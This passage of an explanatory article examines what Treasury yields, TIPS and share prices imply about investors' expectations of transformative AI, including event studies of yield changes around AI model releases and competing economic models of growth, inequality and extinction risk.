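Economists don't agree on the other causes. Haver Analytics, a data company, reports estimates from a Federal Reserve Board model that attribute most of the recent rise in underlying real rates across several economies to the growing supply of government debt. *Whither Real Rates?*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, points to expansionary fiscal policy and a loss of policy credibility in the United States. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested such explanations by adding up the changes in estimated long-run real rates around dates with important news. Those rates had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. News about government budgets accounted for around 20 percent of the rise and news about AI for none of it, so they called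 the rise a puzzle. Because a one-point rise is this hard to explain, the level of yields can't show whether investors give transformative AI a probability of zero or 20 percent.

### Why share prices are harder to interpret

Shares in companies that make AI, or the chips it runs on, might seem a more natural place to look. But extinction would make shares worthless while a boom might make them more valuable, so the two fears and hopes could cancel out in the price. The effect of a boom on its own is also unclear. Faster growth means larger profits in the future, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at the same rate as the economy forever, and we ignore uncertainty,

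price / yearly payment = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + δ + g · (1/σ − 1))

Suppose ρ is 3 percent, there is no risk of extinction, and expected growth increases from 1 to 2 percent. The ratio falls from 25 to 20 if the elasticity σ is 0.5, but rises from 40 to 50 if σ is 2. Faster growth therefore lowers share prices relative to payments when the elasticity is below one. (Chow and colleagues reverse this condition in the 2023 paper, although their example, with an elasticity of 0.1, is correct.) Macroeconomists often assume a value below one and finance researchers a value above one, so even the direction of the effect is disputed.

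The profits may also go to someone other than today's shareholders. A government might nationalize a company that built transformative AI, or the successful company might not be publicly traded, as was true of OpenAI in 2023. According to *Brief #13* of the newsletter Windfall Trust, the 2026 version of the paper finds that the prospect of transformative AI moves interest rates a lot, but could either raise or lower the equity premium.

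### Would traders correct the price?

Inferring a forecast from yields also depends on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information because traders profit by correcting errors. Chow and colleagues calculated that if long-term rates were three percentage points too low, investors were overvaluing US government bonds by about $1 trillion. They doubted that traders would pass up such a large profit. As an example of traders' foresight, they cited a 461 percent jump in the share prices of lithium producers after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while lithium's use in the bombs was still secret.

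The incentive is weaker for bets on transformative AI, because someone who correctly bets on extinction can't collect, and someone who correctly bets on a boom collects when everyone is rich and money matters much less. Chow and colleagues replied that traders don't have to wait for the outcome. They can sell borrowed bonds today and take their profit when other investors come to agree with them and yields rise, as long as money is still useful then. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that this fails if AI kills everyone before most investors notice the danger, but they thought that would require both a very sudden takeover and very inattentive markets.

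Their other answer was that people can gain by borrowing, since a borrower gets the money now and repays it when it is worth little or when no lender is left. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance of extinction next year, and otherwise expected the same income as now, should be willing to borrow at any rate below 100 percent. Borrowing avoids the problem of when the bet pays off, but few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's interest rate. Traders who sell borrowed bonds usually have to leave the proceeds as collateral, so they can't spend the money before extinction.

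Commenters on the post raised a more practical problem. One argued that the traders who control most of the money had probably never estimated the chance of transformative AI, so bond prices might contain no information about it. Others found this hard to believe given how much attention AI was getting. But traders who did expect transformative AI would also need enough money to move bond prices. A commenter noted that even a convinced employee of the trading firm Jane Street would have to leave and find a backer with at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because the firm doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt at the time, so a small group of believers could be right without moving yields much.

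This objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI now attracts far more money and attention. In the interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin said that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars in the belief that another industrial revolution was near. But the money believers invest in building AI raises bond yields only by increasing the demand for borrowing, whereas a bet against bonds would raise them directly. Low yields are better evidence of what the owners of most wealth expect than of what the best-informed people expect.

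### Could a boom leave rates low?

The argument about growth assumes that people who become much richer will value an extra dollar much less, but new goods could prevent this. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objected that growth brings things nobody could buy before as well as more of the same goods, which would soon satisfy people. If AI led to expensive treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save more. Chow and colleagues accept the point, citing a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep marginal utility high however much consumption grows.

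Concern for relative status has a similar effect. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, a boom that enriched everyone equally would leave marginal utility unchanged, and nobody would save less in anticipation. Chow and colleagues reply that rates would still rise to the extent that people also care about their own consumption in absolute terms. New goods and status change the prediction only for a boom, because extinction would end the value of saving under any of these preferences. With such preferences, low yields would still be evidence against a widespread expectation of extinction, but much weaker evidence against an expectation of rapid growth.

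Uncertainty can lower rates even when people care only about ordinary consumption. In the formula from the first section, with γ = 4, one extra point of expected growth raises the safe rate by four points. An increase in the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth from 2 to about 7 percent would cancel that rise. OECD countries experienced a standard deviation of 8.7 percent between 1914 and 1947. Chow and colleagues tested a mild form of this uncertainty by adding a 20 percent chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053. Under Cotra's forecast, this reduced the predicted increase in the 30-year rate from about three points to 2.1.

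Stagnation is much milder than the disasters that Barro counted, and a chance that AI would cause a deep but survivable collapse would lower rates further. A household that expects to lose its income to AI has the same reason to save, even if the economy is booming. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which unequal gains lower the safe rate while growth accelerates. Chow and colleagues had already argued, in response to the point about inequality, that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates and that growth of 30 percent could not happen without benefiting most people.

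## What have bond yields done when new AI models appeared, and why?

Many things affect bond yields, so their level is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI. An event study avoids part of this problem by looking only at how yields change around the dates when news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the dates when companies released new AI models. Yields should have risen if impressive models made investors think that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

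The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT's in November 2022 to GPT-5.2's in December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi focused on government bonds because share prices also depend on expected profits.

News about a model can get out before its release. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. The study therefore measures the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again with 30 days on each side. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many windows overlap. To separate the effects of overlapping releases, the study uses a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the releases whose windows include that day.

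On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around the release of a new AI model and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

### Could it be chance?

Thirty dates make a small sample, and yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance alone would produce such a fall. They first drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. They then kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days. This second test remains valid if one company's release prompts another's, but it requires a long stretch of later data, so it leaves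 out the eight dates after July 7, 2025.

They also separated good news about the pace of AI progress from bad news, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The p-values in the table measure how likely a change at least this extreme would be if releases had no connection with yields. They are corrected for testing many maturities and two kinds of bond.

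| Releases | Test | 15-day windows | 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases, and the evidence for those falls is fairly strong in the shorter windows. Results for the longer windows are weaker, and most are not significant at the 5 percent level. The correction also doesn't account for testing two windows. Doubling the smaller p-value in each row does, and in the random-date test this raises the p-value to 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for good-news releases. In a separate test, larger moves to an earlier forecast were associated with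 larger falls in yields over 15 days (p = 0.003), but there was no clear relationship over 30 days (p = 0.441).

A few dates could also have a large influence on the result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any one date makes little difference. With two or three dates removed, yields still fall around good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. The fall remains significant at longer maturities after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of news coverage.

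Neither the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, nor the share price of Nvidia, which supplies chips to several AI companies, clearly responded to either kind of release. Lower interest rates should by themselves have raised share prices. Perhaps investors also expected lower profits or wanted a larger premium for holding shares, or perhaps share prices vary too much to reveal an effect of this size.

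It is also puzzling that yields did not rise around the bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were still good news, just less good than the others. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the 17 good-news ones. But the forecast was above 95 percent by late 2023, so almost all of this movement came from releases in 2022 and 2023, and it can't explain much about the later releases.

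### What the simplest model implies

The study first appeared in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. In the September 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the fall in yields as a sign that investors expected less growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary for general readers, suggested that investors might doubt that AI would broadly raise living standards. The 2026 version still concludes that investors take transformative AI seriously, but it drops the conclusion that they are pessimistic about growth, because other economic models can explain falling yields even if investors expect more growth.

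The earlier interpretation comes from a model with a single typical investor, where an extreme outcome is anything that makes asset payments irrelevant because everyone is dead or already has all they want. As in the earlier formula for the safe rate, if uncertainty doesn't change, the long-term real rate changes by γ times the change in expected growth, plus the change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

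Andrews and Farboodi used TIPS yields to estimate the real interest rates investors expected on loans starting ten or more years ahead. These rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per model release, compared with other dates. With γ = 2, that means investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or some mixture of the two. Greater uncertainty about growth seems to explain little of the fall, because it should have lowered the most distant rates most, and rates fell by about the same amount at every distance.

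Each of these changes looks small, but over 30 releases they add up to a fall of 1.47 points in yearly growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk. The fall in growth would remove most of the 1.8 percent that Chow and colleagues assumed would continue without transformative AI. The fall in risk is possible only if investors began with a yearly risk of at least 2.93 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the low real yields of 2022. The totals assume that nothing between releases reversed the changes, but even so, Andrews and Farboodi thought the estimates surprisingly large. They also doubted the model's assumptions, especially that people can insure themselves against every risk.

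Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS provides a separate check on the extreme outcomes. If two such bonds pay out on the same date, and an extreme outcome would make both worthless to their owners, the chance of avoiding that outcome cancels from the ratio of their prices, as it did with the options discussed earlier. A change in investors' estimate of that chance alone would therefore have left the ratio the same. Instead, ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS. The change was marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more, and became more significant as maturity increased. Investors therefore seem to have changed their views about something else, probably long-run inflation. They might also have lowered their estimate of extinction risk, so the test rules out only the claim that nothing else changed.

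### Open and closed models

The 30 release dates in the main sample belong to companies that keep their leading models closed, which means customers can use them but can't download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between late 2022 and 2025. Over 15-day windows, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open-weight release. For all the releases together, the change was close to zero.

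The pace of AI progress alone does not easily explain this. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved similarly around open and closed releases, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields according to whether the forecast moved earlier or later. The model's capability and its distance from the best available model made no clear difference either. Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open ones to spread the gains more widely. Or open models may lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would push rates up.

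The difference between open and closed releases was the best supported of these results. In some tests, the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from their general trend. Companies might also have released the two kinds of model at times when yields were moving for unrelated reasons. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, and still found lower yields around good-news releases, though the result was less statistically significant.

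### Why good news might lower yields

In the 2026 model of unequal gains mentioned in the previous section, by New York University economist Caleb Maresca, AI automates most human labor and the gains go largely to people who own risky assets. The households whose saving determines the safe rate may then expect to consume less, and so save more, even as total consumption grows. In the baseline results that Marginal Revolution quotes, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, the safe rate falls to nearly zero, and the equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Yields in the model fall only slightly at every maturity, which resembles the pattern around AI model releases.

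An earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), predicted that yields would rise. It assumed that AI would take over all human work and that each household's share of the resulting income would depend on how much capital it owned when that happened. Households therefore compete to own capital beforehand. Bonds don't bring a share of AI's income, so borrowers have to offer much more interest to persuade anyone to hold them. One-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. Workers lose income to AI in both models, but falling yields fit the later model better because bonds protect people against that loss in it.

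*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies the logic of rare disasters to people who lose out from AI. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.) In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption falls by 25 percent, so at γ = 4 an extra unit of consumption becomes about 3.2 times as valuable. Shares in AI companies pay well in this situation. If it has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, they become about twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap, because the shares' payoff is useless to the household if everyone dies.

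Chen's subject is share prices, but the same disaster would make safe bonds more valuable. With these numbers, the formula from the first section implies that a 1 percent yearly chance of losing a quarter of one's consumption lowers the safe rate by about 2.2 percentage points. A model release would therefore have to raise that chance by only about 0.045 percentage points to lower the rate by the observed 0.098 points. Yields would fall because people had become more afraid, as in the models where disaster risk varies over time. But if AI shares insure against this disaster, their prices should rise at the same time, and Nvidia's showed no clear response. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a lot of other news affects a single company's share price.

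Rising inequality could also lower rates because rich people save more of their income. In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who value wealth for its own sake. The long-run interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire to hold it. As they grow richer, they accept a lower return. In the January 2026 version, Caballero emphasized that this makes it easier to finance further investment in AI. The July version adds an important complication. While companies are still building up their AI capital, their demand for funds raises the interest rate, and it falls below its original level only once enough capital is in place.

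Caballero considers the fall in long-term yields around model releases consistent with that lower long-run rate. Shorter-term yields fit less well. If investors expected several years of heavy investment followed by low interest rates, short-term TIPS yields should have risen. Instead, TIPS yields fell most at the shortest maturities around good-news releases, while Treasury yields fell by similar amounts at most maturities.

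The last of the main explanations drops the assumption that US government debt is perfectly safe. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that faster growth makes the government better able to repay its debt, because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Using such estimates, Kung, Lustig and Paron calculated that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points (a note at the end of their post gives 1.01). If the 0.7 figure is right, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.014 points for yields to fall by 0.1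 points.

Such a small revision is easier to believe than the changes the simplest model requires, and it would mean that falling yields reflect optimism. But the effect depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, and Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. There is also little sign that investors came to see the debt as safer. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the price of insurance against a US government default, which should fall when default becomes less likely. Apart from some movement early in the windows around good-news releases, the price moved much as it did around random dates.

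Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields around good-news releases, and the gap between them narrowed slightly if anything. If only government debt had become safer, the gap should have widened. Good news about AI might also make companies safer, so this doesn't rule out safer government debt as the explanation, but it suggests that something lowered interest rates more generally.

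### Investment points to faster growth

Other observers agree with Halperin that borrowing for data centers affects yields. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, identify long-term corporate bonds as one way this borrowing could affect interest rates. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that Treasury yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly because of the many new bonds. This is consistent with the event studies, because steady borrowing can push yields up over a year even if they dip around model releases.

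The same spending may show what the companies' managers expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up actual and projected investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and they put it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. They then asked how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even.

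Their calculation assumes that a quarter of the companies' capital wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out, the companies had about $620 billion of capital. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor B, and the companies increase their capital by the same factor. Over four years they have to replace the original capital once, pay for the expansion, and replace the larger stock three times:

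total investment / original capital = 0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B

Investment for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, about four times the original capital, which gives B ≈ 2.7. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers may be wrong, or that each may be investing in the hope of taking the whole market. But when they repeated the calculation assuming that each company expected to be the only survivor, the required productivity increase still ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

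They also allowed for further booms of the same size. With a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. For later years they inferred a boom probability of about 4 percent a year, which gives expected long-term growth of around 7 percent a year. This last estimate depends on share prices as well as investment. The S&P 500 had a dividend yield of about 1 percent, and they assumed investors wanted a real return of 8 percent, so dividends had to grow by 7 percent a year. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, which the dividend yield leaves out, so the growth investors expect for the whole economy could be considerably lower.

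Even with 7 percent expected growth, the safe rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three points. The safe rate rises so little because most of the expected growth comes from rare booms, which have little effect on bond prices, as in the thirty-year example. If investors were certain of five extra points of growth, the safe rate would rise by five points under the same preferences.

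Bond yields can therefore stay modest even when investors expect high growth, provided that the growth is uncertain enough. The falls in yields around AI model releases are harder to reconcile with Wachter and Wachter's model, because a higher chance of a boom should still raise the safe rate a little. Their model assumes that wages adjust smoothly, so it leaves out households that grow poorer while the economy booms, as some do in Maresca's 2026 model and in Chen's.
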